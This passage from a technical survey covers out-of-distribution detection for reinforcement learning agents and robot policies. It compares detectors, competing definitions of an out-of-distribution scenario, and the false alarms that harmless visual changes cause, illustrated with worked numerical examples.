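The entropy of the trained policy, the version a developer would deploy, was the weakest score in the comparison. Its detection performance ranged from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.76 across the eight policies. The best detector used a copy of the policy saved after the first of 150 training updates.

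Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that matter for playing well. If so, the early copy is useful for its features rather than for what it has learned about acting, which undermines the method's premise. Entropy fell during training, as they predicted, but detection got worse. Lower entropy on familiar levels helps detection only if entropy stays higher on new ones.

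Deng and colleagues compared several such scores in a different task. Their agent learned to reach a goal in the upper-left of four rooms, then served as a teacher for a second agent, whose goal was sometimes in the lower-right room instead. The teacher should give advice only when the goal is in the upper-left room. Neither the top action probability nor the entropy meaningfully separated the two cases. The energy score did better, and it improved further when the researchers also trained the teacher to give high energies to examples of unfamiliar states. Random points from the whole observation space worked about as well for this training as examples from the new task.

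Energy has some theoretical support here. Deng and colleagues calculate how one training step changes the energy of a visited state in which the agent took action a. With the sign convention used for classifiers, where lower energy means more familiar, and the softmax temperature set to 1, the change is approximately

ΔE = −ηA · (πₐ − Σⱼ πⱼ²)

Here η is the step size, and the advantage A is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the probabilities of three actions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the sum of their squares is 0.66. Reinforcing the most probable action gives 0.8 − 0.66 = 0.14, which lowers the energy. Reinforcing either of the others gives 0.1 − 0.66 = −0.56, which raises it. Near the end of training, the most probable action is usually the best one, so energy tends to fall in the states the agent visits. The calculation covers only those states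 and, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee that the energy of an unvisited state stays high.

### Mahalanobis distance with actions in place of classes

Using the Mahalanobis detector on an agent requires a substitute for the classes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the actions. The method, later called MDX, groups recorded states by the action the policy chose in them and fits a Gaussian distribution to the policy network's features for each group. A new state is anomalous if its features lie far from all of these distributions. A robust variant fits the distributions so that a few extreme states cannot distort them.

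The experiments used Atari games and three kinds of anomaly: random noise, adversarial perturbations (small changes calculated to mislead the network) and frames from a different game. According to the paper, these experiments confirm that the method is effective.

Actions are an imperfect substitute for classes because states that share an action can have little else in common. For example, a car brakes for both red lights and pedestrians. If one feature is close to −5 at red lights and close to +5 near pedestrians, with equally many of both, the "brake" group has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 25. A familiar red light then has a squared distance, scaled by the variance, of about 25/25 = 1. An unknown state at 0, where there are no training data, has a distance of 0 and so looks more normal than either familiar state. Training a classifier makes this problem less likely because it pushes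 the network to give all cats similar features. A policy has to give red lights and pedestrians the same action, but they may need different handling a moment later.

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a more recent detector that doesn't use action groups. It computes the Mahalanobis distance in a learned representation of the physical system's observations, and the result determines whether the trained policy or another controller should be in charge.

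### Were these tests about agents at all?

Müller and colleagues argue that most such work is traditional anomaly detection "in disguise", in which reinforcement learning only supplies the data. They include PEOC, which several of them had worked on, in this criticism. They compare it to the simplest method for classifiers, except that it uses entropy over actions instead of classes. They describe the Mahalanobis work as a conventional detector applied to feature vectors, one observation at a time.

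The main objection is to the anomalies used to test these methods. Noise is easy to simulate, so developers can train a network to withstand it. It is unrealistic to assume an attacker who can alter the agent's observations directly and use its network to calculate the changes. Frames from another game differ so much in objects, colors and texture that an ordinary pretrained vision model could probably pick them out. None of the methods treats observations as a sequence, so none could notice weak brakes or a delayed sensor.

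The criticism applies most to the Atari tests. UBOOD's tests changed something that mattered for the task and lowered the agent's return, and CoinRun's new levels were new problems in the same game. But these tests also amount to classifying single states, and none of them changed how the environment responds to an action.

Müller and colleagues want to detect anomalies that are part of the environment, such as road workers or unknown traffic signs, and that may develop over time. They propose describing the environment by a hidden context that governs its states and dynamics and can drift within an episode. The detector would have to determine whether the agent is in a familiar context. They also expect it to work without rewards and to flag an anomaly within a few time steps.

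They do not think every anomaly is dangerous, but they also do not want detectors to ignore everything irrelevant to the task. Their example is a car whose only goal is to get from one place to another on the highway. Signs of a forest fire beside the road do not affect its driving, so a policy trained to disregard the scenery would drive on. An anomaly detector could report the signs of fire to the operator. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the operator wants to know, which the reward function may not fully include.

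### Experimenting instead of watching

Even a detector that follows the whole sequence can learn only from what the agent does. A car on an empty highway may not brake for an hour. If its brakes have failed, the data will not show it until the car needs to stop. In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) conclude that an agent should actively test its environment.

They illustrate this with an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds. If an engine fails, the agent, which knows only crosswinds, may attribute the poor response to strong wind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might turn the nose from side to side and conclude from the sluggish response that an engine is at fault.

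GalilAI describes an environment by its causal factors, which are properties such as mass, friction or the state of a motor that affect what an action does. Training varies some of these factors and holds the rest constant. An environment is out of distribution only if a constant factor changes, so new values of the varied factors do not count. For a robot trained on cubes of many masses and sizes, an unseen combination of mass and size is acceptable, but a broken motor is not. Unlike the "everything new is dangerous" assumption, this definition allows for some generalization.

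The method has three steps:

1. The agent finds the training environments that most resemble the present one. If a cube will not lift, these are the environments with heavy cubes.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose outcomes divide all these environments, including the present one, into two clearly separate clusters.
3. If the present environment ends up alone in its cluster, the agent concludes that a factor has changed that was constant in training.

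The search in the second step maximizes the smallest distance between the clusters minus the largest distance within each. Suppose that trying to lift raises three heavy cubes by 0, 1 and 2 millimeters and the present cube by 1. The best possible division scores 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so lifting can't distinguish a heavy cube from a weak motor. Now the robot waves a finger in the air. In the three training environments the finger moves 30, 31 and 32 millimeters, and in the present one it moves 5. The score is 25 − 2 − 0 = 23, and the present environment is alone in its cluster. The motor is at fault. (The numbers are invented.)

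Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI on a simulated three-fingered robot and on three simulated walking and running robots, with ten random seeds per condition. On the three-fingered robot, it raised no false alarms and detected every change in the sensors' frame rate, but it detected changes in motor damping or block mass only if they were large enough. Small changes were also harder to detect on the other robots. On two of them, it often missed a body mass of 0.8 or 1.2 times normal, and it had limited success with gravity close to the usual 9.8 m/s². A simpler method, which learned a model of each environment and compared the models' predictions, either missed many changes or raised many false alarms.

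Some of the experiments the agents found are easy to interpret. One agent let itself fall freely to measure gravity without its own mass affecting the result, which is why the method is named after Galileo. Others used their bodies as sails to detect wind, or stood on their heads to test their mass without involving friction.

Experimental actions are also undesirable in a real robot at work. The agent has to interrupt its task to experiment, and finding a good experiment means trying many action sequences, some of them in an environment that may already be faulty. The agent also needs access to the similar training environments to see what the same actions do there. The search and the comparison are easy in a simulator, but an aircraft on its final approach has no time for either.

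## When does a whole scenario count as out of distribution?

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a scenario out of distribution for an agent. Haider, Roscher and colleagues wrote in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) that the field had no common understanding of the term. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues still found no consensus. According to Mittag and colleagues, some researchers look for states that differ from training, while others look for transitions, observations, rewards or trajectories that do. A scenario can match training in some of these respects and differ in others.

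An example helps to compare the definitions. A camera-guided robot arm has learned to carry a box to a goal on a table. The state is the position and motion of the arm and the box, and the observation is the camera image. In training, the wall behind the table was white, the box always weighed the same, the goal was always on the left half of the table and the lens was clean. After training, somebody makes one of four changes: papering the wall, making the box 20 times heavier, moving the goal to the right half or smearing the lens.

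### Anything not met in training

The strictest definition is the "everything new is dangerous" assumption, which treats anything the agent did not encounter in training as unknown. Haider and colleagues (2024) note that this can apply to single states, transitions or entire episodes. If a box jumps 30 centimeters between two readings, both positions may be in the training data even though the transition is not. An episode that starts like one training episode and ends like another may contain only familiar transitions and still be new as a whole.

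The assumption is this strict because it comes with a safety guarantee, but it also means that all four changes count as unknown.

### Seven notions of similarity

A less strict definition also accepts situations similar to those in training, so it needs a measure of similarity. Haider and colleagues describe seven measures: single states, trajectories, process, context, semantics, value and task.

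The simplest measure compares single states by their distance:

sim(s, s′) = −‖s − s′‖

The choice of units affects which states look familiar. Suppose a recorded state has the box at rest at 0.5 meters. In one new state the box is at rest at 0.6 meters, and in another it is at 0.5 meters but sliding at 0.3 meters per second. Their distances from the recorded state are 0.1 and 0.3, so the resting box looks more familiar. If the developers record positions in centimeters but leave speeds in meters per second, the distances become 10 and 0.3, and the sliding box looks more familiar.

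For trajectories, one adds up the distances at each time step:

sim(τ, τ′) = −Σₜ d(τₜ, τ′ₜ)

Suppose the gripper passes through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in training. A gripper that makes the same movement two units further along, through 2, 3, 4 and 5, has a total distance from the training path of 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. A gripper stuck at position 1 has a total distance of only 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 4, so it counts as more similar to training even though it isn't moving. Haider and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a drawing of two paths, a distant one with the right shape and a nearby one with the wrong shape.

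One can instead compare the processes that generate the data, which means comparing the MDPs themselves. If a bell curve described the training data, the density of new states under that curve would serve as a measure. Most MDPs are more complicated, and Haider and colleagues consider it typically intractable to estimate all their parts from interaction alone. A substitute is a dynamics model f_θ, which learns in training to predict the next state. Its error measures how far the new MDP M′ differs from the training MDP M:

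sim(M, M′) = −d(f_θ(s′ₜ, a′ₜ), s′ₜ₊₁)

This compares only the transition functions. A new reward function does not affect the error at all.

Semantic similarity is similarity in meaning. For images, it could depend on the kinds of objects shown instead of the pixels, so a box lit by a new lamp would still count as a box. Haider and colleagues know of no universal way to measure semantic similarity.

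Two states are similar in value if the agent can expect similar future reward from both. Even if the reward were available when the agent is in use, two states with equal value could require different skills. For example, a gripper five steps from a goal on its left can have the same value as a gripper five steps from a goal on its right, even if the agent has only practiced moving left.

The task can also differ while the environment stays the same. A robot that throws boxes passes through different states from one that picks them up, even with the same arm, boxes and table.

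Context remains, and it is the notion that best fits whole scenarios.

### Contexts

A context c collects the properties that may vary between versions of an environment, such as friction or the weight of a box. A contextual MDP is a function that assigns an MDP to each context:

M(c) = (S, A, r_c, f_c, μ₀,c)

The states and actions stay the same, while the reward function, transition function and starting states may depend on the context c. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also lets the context determine the observation function, which turns the state into what the agent sees. In the survey's driving example, the location affects the starting states, weather and lighting affect the observations, the road surface affects the transitions, and the choice of journey affects the reward. For the robot arm, the wallpaper and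 the dirty lens change the observation function, and the heavy box changes the transition function. The moved goal changes the reward function or, if the designer includes the goal's coordinates in the state, the starting states.

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) distinguishes the distribution of training contexts, p_train(c), from that of evaluation contexts, p_eval(c). Because a single draw of c sets the conditions for a whole episode, a scenario can naturally be called out of distribution when its context falls outside p_train(c). If training drew a box's weight uniformly between 1 and 3 kilograms, a 40-kilogram box is out of distribution, but a 2.37-kilogram box is in distribution even if no training box weighed exactly that.

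A scenario can therefore be absent from training and still come from the training distribution. Kirk and colleagues describe the standard test on Procgen, a collection of video games with generated levels. The agent trains on 200 levels and is tested on the full range of levels that the generator can produce. Most test levels are new to the agent, but they come from the same generator. In their CoinRun test of policy entropy, Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents on four levels and labeled new levels from the same generator as novel. That label is correct relative to the four training levels but not relative to the generator.

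Someone also has to decide what belongs in the context and which values count as familiar. Under the definition that Sontakke and colleagues use for GalilAI, a scenario is out of distribution only if a factor that stayed constant during training changes. If training varied the weight of the box, this definition would treat the 40-kilogram box as in distribution, even if the arm couldn't lift it.

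Another restriction of contextual MDPs is that Kirk and colleagues keep the context fixed within an episode, so it can't represent a lens that becomes dirty halfway through. The hidden context that Müller and colleagues propose can drift over time.

### Changed dynamics and changed observations

Haider and colleagues (2023) define out-of-distribution samples as those drawn from Γ(M), the MDP produced by applying a semantic perturbation Γ to the training MDP M. Samples from M itself are in distribution. A semantic perturbation should shift the transition function, either by changing the dynamics or by introducing something new into the world.

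Haider and colleagues exclude sensor noise because it only hides part of the state from the agent, without changing the dynamics. They also argue that classical methods for detecting sensor noise already work for most agents, while hardly anyone had studied changes to the dynamics. A fault that alters the agent's actions does count as out of distribution. If a motor delivers half the force the policy commands, the next state is f(s, a/2) instead of f(s, a), so the same command has a different effect.

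The definition is less clear about changes to other parts of the MDP. The formal statement allows Γ to perturb any part of the MDP, but the explanation requires a shift in the transition function. A scenario in which only the goal has moved is therefore out of distribution under the formal statement but not under the explanation.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, object that this leaves no name for detecting changed observations, which many earlier studies had tested. They also point out that both kinds of change can occur together. In a hailstorm, ice obscures a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery. They therefore define two kinds of anomaly:

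- A sensory anomaly changes the observations that the agent receives and leaves the dynamics unchanged.
- A semantic anomaly changes the transition function P(s′ | s, a).

They call the task of detecting either kind generalized out-of-distribution detection.

Their test environments show how close the two can be, because the same noise produces a sensory or a semantic anomaly depending on where it enters. Suppose a cart at 1.00 meters moves 0.10 meters per step, and the noise is 0.05 meters. For a sensory anomaly, the cart moves to 1.10 and the noise then changes the reading to 1.15. For a semantic anomaly, the noise first shifts the cart itself to 1.05, and the cart then moves to 1.15. The agent reads 1.15 either way. If the next step is free of noise, the readings are 1.20 and 1.25, because only the semantic anomaly moved the cart. (The numbers are invented.)

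The meaning of "semantic" varies between fields and papers. In classification, a semantic shift means new classes, but here a semantic anomaly means changed dynamics. A plastic moose in a field beside the road is a semantic shift only in the classification sense, because the car has never seen that class but the moose doesn't affect how the car moves. Worn brakes are a semantic anomaly as defined here, even though they introduce no new class. In 2024 Haider and colleagues used the word both for similarity of meaning and for physical changes to their robot's task. Hodge and colleagues define a "sensory" shift by transitions whose probability differs from their probability during development, which is close to what Nasvytis and colleagues call semantic.

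### Transitions with a different probability

Prashant and colleagues consider definitions based on changed dynamics incomplete because an agent can also have difficulty in an unchanged environment. They distinguish between environment-based cases, where the transition function differs from the one in training, and state-based cases, where the agent reaches states in which its policy is uncertain. The policy may be uncertain because the agent had too little training in those states or because the outcomes are inherently random.

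They define a transition as out of distribution if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. Let T_t be the transition function as the agent experienced it in training, T_d the one in deployment and δ a tolerance. The first version of their condition is

P( T_t(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) ≠ T_d(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) ) > δ

For example, closing the gripper and raising the arm might lift the training box 99% of the time and the heavy box 60% of the time, so the transition from "box on table" to "box in the air" has a different probability. Because T_t comes from the agent's experience, it is unreliable in states the agent rarely visited, so the condition can also detect a lack of training.

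It does not catch outcomes that were random in training and are just as random in use. Prashant and colleagues want to flag these too, so they replace the condition with

P( E[s] ≠ s₂ ) > δ

Here E[s] is the next state expected from training, and s₂ is the state that follows in deployment. If states are categories, the most frequent next state can replace the average.

The second condition departs from the usual meaning of "out of distribution". Suppose an agent plays a dice game with the same fair die in training and in deployment. Whichever number is treated as the most frequent, the next roll differs from it with probability 5/6. If the tolerance is below 5/6, every roll counts as out of distribution, even though nothing has changed and the agent may play well. With continuous states, the next state almost never equals the average exactly, so a usable version of the condition must also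 specify how close the two must be.

Comparing only transition functions can miss scenarios that are out of distribution. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that ends up among unfamiliar states and actions even though every transition is still predictable. For example, the robot's box might slide to a far corner of the table, where it obeys the same physics but the policy has never had to reach for it.

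### Higher cost than in training

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition on the policy's performance. They reason that a drone whose policy is insensitive to color and lighting should not raise an alarm when these change, but should respond to changes that affect its flight, such as more obstacles.

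Let C_E(π) be the cost, between 0 and 1, that policy π incurs in environment E over one episode. For a grasping robot, the cost could be 0 for lifting the object and 1 for failing. D is the distribution of environments in training and D′ the distribution in use. Then D′ is out of distribution if

E_{E′∼D′}[C_{E′}(π)] > E_{E∼D}[C_E(π)]

If the expected cost is the same or lower, D′ is within distribution.

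Since π appears on both sides, whether a scenario is out of distribution depends on the policy. Suppose one policy fails with 1% of training boxes and 18% of heavy ones, while a policy with a firmer grip fails with 1% of each. The heavy boxes are out of distribution only for the first policy. Because the comparison is with training, a scenario can be within distribution even if the policy often fails in it. For example, an unfamiliar building is within distribution for a policy that fails 40% of the time there and 50% of the time in training.

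Whether a scenario counts as out of distribution also depends on the cost function. In the drone experiments of Farid and colleagues, the cost is max(0, 1 − d/d₀), where d is the drone's smallest distance to an obstacle and d₀ is a threshold that they vary from 100 to 1,000 millimeters. Suppose d is always 600 millimeters in training and 400 in a new building. With d₀ = 500, the cost rises from 0 to 1 − 400/500 = 0.2, so the building is out of distribution. With d₀ = 300, the cost is 0 in both places, so the building is within distribution.

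The definition applies to a distribution of environments. A single failed grasp doesn't make a scenario out of distribution, because the policy sometimes fails in training too.

### Four changes under six definitions

The table applies these definitions to the robot arm. It also includes the broad definition from *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, which counts a condition as out of distribution if any component of the loop between agent and environment diverges from training. "Yes" means out of distribution.

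| Definition | New wallpaper | Box 20 times heavier | Moved goal | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not met in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any component diverges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shifted transition function (Haider and colleagues, 2023) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sensory or semantic anomaly (Nasvytis and colleagues) | Yes, sensory | Yes, semantic | Neither | Yes, sensory |
| Changed transition probability (Prashant and colleagues, first condition) | No | Yes, when the arm moves the box | No | No |
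| Higher expected cost (Farid and colleagues) | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy |

The wallpaper makes every camera image new, so it is out of distribution under the strictest definition. It doesn't change how the arm and the box move, so the transition function stays the same if the state is defined as position and motion. But many agents that work from images have no separate physical state, and their designers treat the image as the state. Each image showing the wallpaper is then an unfamiliar state, and Prashant and colleagues could count it as a state-based case. The same applies to the dirty lens.

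Definitions based on dynamics leave out cases like the moved goal. Since the goal was always on the left in training, the policy may have learned to carry every box to the left and ignore where the goal is. When the goal moves to the right, the policy fails every time. The arm and the box still move exactly as they did in training, so even a perfect model of the dynamics would not detect anything unusual.

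In the grid test from *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, only the start and the goal moved, and the agents' returns fell. This kind of change is realistic. *Explore-Go* (2024) studies tasks that differ only in their starting state, which it describes as a common setting in research on generalization. Moving the goal also changes the starting state if the state includes the goal's coordinates.

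The definitions mostly agree on the heavy box. When Haider and colleagues made the box 20 times heavier, their simulated robot succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes, down from 99, so the expected cost apparently rose as well for that policy.

### How large must a change be?

No two boxes weigh exactly the same, so if any difference in transition functions counted, almost every real scenario would be out of distribution. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires the data to deviate "substantially" from training, a term that sets no specific threshold.

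In 2023, Haider and colleagues considered two extremes. A minor perturbation leaves the MDP almost the same, so the policy should perform as before and the detector should not raise an alarm. A severe perturbation should harm the policy's performance and trigger an alarm. In their experiments, minor changes altered physical parameters or actions by 1%, and severe ones altered them by up to 100%. They do not specify how a detector should treat perturbations in between.

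They also chose the severe settings so that the policy would visibly suffer without failing completely. This makes the definition depend partly on performance, although it is formally about dynamics, and a large change in dynamics does not always hurt performance. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the severe disturbances reduced the reward by only 2% because the policy corrected for them. An alarm would be right given the size of the physical change, but hard to justify given its effect on the policy.

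*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a given disturbance setting does not mean the same thing in every environment, and that a higher setting does not always have a larger effect. The researchers therefore measured how much each disturbance altered the recorded data before they tested any detector, and they rejected 15 of 54 combinations of disturbance and environment. Delayed observations failed in four of the six environments because the measured effect fell significantly as the setting rose. This may be because a robot with a regular stride repeats its movements, so a reading that is one full stride old looks almost like a current one.

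This method keeps researchers from choosing disturbances that suit their own detector. But it still measures how much the data change, and an operator may care more about how much the policy's performance drops.

Under the definition by Farid and colleagues, any increase in expected cost counts as out of distribution, even from 0.100 to 0.101. The robot can't confirm such a small difference in a handful of trials, so their detectors can also return "unknown" near the border. A developer could instead require a minimum increase, such as 0.05. That minimum would depend on how much loss is acceptable in the application, which can't be determined from training data.

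### Could one definition serve every purpose?

Kirk and colleagues doubt that a single measure can capture how well agents generalize, because generalization problems are so varied that their objectives may conflict. They recommend testing agents in specific kinds of settings. A single definition of an out-of-distribution scenario faces a similar difficulty, since people want alarms for different reasons.

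A maintenance engineer wants to know about the dirty lens before it causes an accident, even if the robot still delivers every box. A definition based on cost can't provide this warning, because the cost stays the same until the policy starts to fail. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that an MDP can in theory change drastically without affecting the reward. For the car with failed brakes on an empty highway, the expected cost over the next minute may not change, although the car is no longer safe to drive. Calculating the expected cost over a longer period or a broader range of traffic would account for the danger, but only if the developer knew to include it.

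A warehouse manager who doesn't want the robot to stop for every new poster on the wall needs a definition that accounts for the policy's performance. Safety engineers may still prefer the strict definition during the first weeks of use, when they have little evidence about what the policy can handle.

One practical solution is to record, for each test scenario, which part of the MDP or the observations changed and how much worse the policy performed. The moved goal would then be recorded as a change in the reward or starting states with a large drop in performance, and the wallpaper as a change in observations with whatever drop researchers measure. If there is no drop, the wallpaper is harmless even though training did not include it.

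## Why do harmless visual changes cause false alarms?

A detector fitted to a robot arm's camera images will often raise an alarm when the wallpaper changes, even if the change doesn't affect how many boxes the arm delivers, because the detector's score measures how unusual an image looks. The training images don't show which parts of the scene matter for the task, so the detector has no basis for ignoring the wall.

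### A repainted wall and a narrow gap

Suppose a robot 0.5 meters wide drives through gaps between shelves, and a detector describes each camera image by two features. (All numbers in this example are invented.) In training, wall brightness had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. Gap width had a mean of 1.0 meter and a standard deviation of 0.2 meters. If the two features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

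D = ((brightness − 0.50) / 0.02)² + ((gap − 1.0) / 0.2)²

Suppose somebody repaints the walls, and their brightness rises to 0.60. This adds (0.10/0.02)² = 25 to the squared distance, although the robot drives as well as before. A gap of 0.6 meters is dangerous because it leaves only 5 centimeters on either side of the robot, but it adds only (0.4/0.2)² = 4.

If both features follow bell curves, D exceeds 9.2 in 1% of normal images. With the threshold at 9.2, the repainted wall triggers an alarm but the narrow gap does not. Under the old paint, a gap would trigger an alarm only if it were narrower than 0.39 meters, which is too narrow for the robot to fit through. A threshold just under 4 would catch the 0.6-meter gap but also flag 13.5% of normal images.

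The formula divides each deviation by how much the feature varied in training. The gaps varied because the task is about gaps, but the wall color stayed the same because there was no reason to change it. The detector is therefore most sensitive to features that stayed constant in training, whether or not they matter to the task.

Detectors that work on raw pixels also give more weight to changes that cover large areas. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, for example, is the sum of the squared errors over all pixels. Suppose a repainted wall covers 2,000 pixels and the autoencoder gets each one wrong by 0.1. The wall adds 2,000 × 0.1² = 20 to the error. A small obstacle that covers 16 pixels, each wrong by 0.5, adds only 16 × 0.5² = 4.

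Developers can vary the wall color when they record normal data. If brightness then has a standard deviation of 0.10, the new paint adds only 1 to the squared distance. But this helps only with changes they anticipated, and it is safe only if the policy works across the whole range of colors.

### How harmless changes swamp the real alarms

Harmless changes are a bigger problem when they are more common than harmful ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 episodes, 100 contain a harmless visual change and 10 contain a harmful one. Suppose also that the detector raises an alarm in 95% of episodes with anything new and in 5% of the rest.

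| Episodes | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless visual change | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Harmful change | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Nothing new | 890 | 5% | 44.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 149 |

Only 9.5 of the 149 alarms, about 6%, are for harmful changes. On a benchmark that labels every changed episode as an anomaly, 104.5 of the same alarms, or 70%, would be correct.

Flagging fewer ordinary episodes barely helps. If the detector flagged 1% of them instead of 5%, the share of justified alarms would rise only to 8%, because the 95 alarms about harmless changes would remain. If it instead flagged harmless changes at the same 5% rate as ordinary episodes, the share would be 16%. If it flagged only 1% of both, the share would be 49%.

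*EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after deployment, says that false alarms lead humans to take over runs that would have succeeded. It adds that robots also often fail in familiar setups, for instance because an object slips, so a takeover should depend on whether the policy is failing and not on whether the scene looks unfamiliar.

### Classifiers' detectors have the same weakness

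Standard tests of image detectors long hid this problem. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) point out in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that benchmarks either left out restyled images of known classes or counted them as novel. Their full-spectrum setting, which OpenOOD later adopted, counts such images as familiar.

One classifier was trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The familiar test images were 10,000 more MNIST digits, 26,032 photographed house numbers and 9,298 digits from a third collection. The table gives the AUROC for several kinds of novel images.

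| Novel images | Softmax, MNIST digits only | Softmax, restyled digits included | Style-corrected score, restyled digits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Clothing | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Textures | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

An AUROC of 0.33 means that in two out of three pairs, the digit wrongly got a higher anomaly score than the letter. Restyled digits make up 78% of the familiar images, so they largely determine this result.

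Yang and colleagues also show that a detector can do almost perfectly on the older test without using the content of the images. They described each image only by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly capture style, such as contrast and texture. A model of these numbers separated MNIST digits from each kind of novel image in the table with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

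Their style-corrected score subtracts the part of the novelty that style explains:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here p(x) is the probability of the image's high-level features under a model of the training data, and p(xₙ) is the probability of its style statistics. In an invented example, a house number has log p(x) = −20 and log p(xₙ) = −15, while a letter in a familiar style has log p(x) = −12 and log p(xₙ) = −2. The house number is stranger by log p(x) alone, but subtracting log p(xₙ) gives the house number −5 and the letter −10, so the letter is stranger.

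The correction made the biggest difference for a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its familiar test images included X-rays from other hospitals. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.11 for telling these familiar images from CT scans, which means it ranked the CT scan as the more normal image in about 89% of pairs. The corrected score had an AUROC of 0.995. But on CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC was only 0.53, little better than guessing.

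The full-spectrum setting may overstate the problem for an operator. It counts a house number as familiar even if the classifier misreads it, although an alarm about a misread number is useful. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) therefore looks separately at restyled images that the classifier still labeled correctly. None of the seven detectors it tested could reject most new classes without also rejecting many of these images.

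The style correction relies on labels to show that style is irrelevant. A house number 7 and a handwritten 7 have the same label, so the difference between them can't matter. For an agent, nothing guarantees that style is irrelevant. Dusk mainly changes the brightness and contrast of a camera image, which the corrected score discounts, but a driving policy may be unable to handle dusk.

### How often this happens with robots

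The most direct recent measurements come from robot policies that follow written instructions. These policies learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards, but developers also freeze them before use. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, ran such policies in LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks with altered scenes. They recorded how often two novelty detectors raised an alarm in successful runs.

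Both detectors score the policy's observation embedding, a list of numbers that its network computes from what the robot observes. The first fits a probability model to normal embeddings and flags improbable ones. The second, random network distillation, trains one network to predict the output of another, randomly initialized network on normal embeddings. A large prediction error means the embedding is unfamiliar. The thresholds came from 20 successful runs per task.

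| What changed | Successful runs flagged, probability model | Successful runs flagged, random network distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 73% | 71% |
| Background | 67% | 67% |
| Sensor noise | 69% | 67% |
| Camera position | 68% | 78% |
| Object layout | 50% | 57% |
| Robot's starting state | 51% | 54% |

The detectors also caught 98% to 100% of failures, but this is less impressive because they flagged most of the successful runs too. False alarm rates were higher for changes in lighting and background than for moved objects or a new starting state, even though moving an object changes what the robot has to do and repainting the background doesn't. This fits the two-feature example. The gap between lighting and background is too small to interpret, because the lighting figures varied by 10 to 13 percentage points between training runs.

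In tests with a real robot arm, Römer and colleagues added unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, to the background. The two novelty detectors flagged 51% and 60% of successful runs and caught 90% and 98% of failures. A score based on disagreement between two copies of the policy flagged only 13% of successful runs, but it caught 60% of failures.

Summing scores over a window of time, as Römer et al. (2025) did, filters out a single odd frame. But a repainted wall is in every frame, so the sum stays high for the whole episode.

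Visual changes do not always cause false alarms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tested its probability-model detector in simulation with a bumped camera and found that thresholds set on normal runs still identified failures well. On real robots with new starting conditions, thresholds worked better when they were specific to the new environment. Setting such thresholds requires successful runs from that environment, and an operator who has collected them already knows much of what the detector was supposed to reveal.

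### Harmless for which policy?

The same change can be harmless for one policy and harmful for another. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) ran two robot policies, π₀ and OpenVLA, 2,406 times each on the same set of altered LIBERO-Plus scenes. π₀ succeeded in 64.3% of its runs and OpenVLA in 28.8%. A detector that flagged every run would therefore be wrong 64% of the time for π₀ and 29% for OpenVLA. Any detector that uses only the scene has to give the same result for both policies, even when one succeeds and the other fails.

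The type of change that does the most damage also differs between policies. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) found that some policies' success rates fell most when the background texture changed, while others' fell most when the lighting, sensor noise or wording of the instruction changed. Developers therefore can't draw up one list of harmless changes for all robots.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered only the images that OpenVLA received. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%, but with rescaled colors it had no failures in 100 episodes. The color result comes from a single random seed and is odd, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. It is therefore weak evidence that color changes are harmless, even for this policy.

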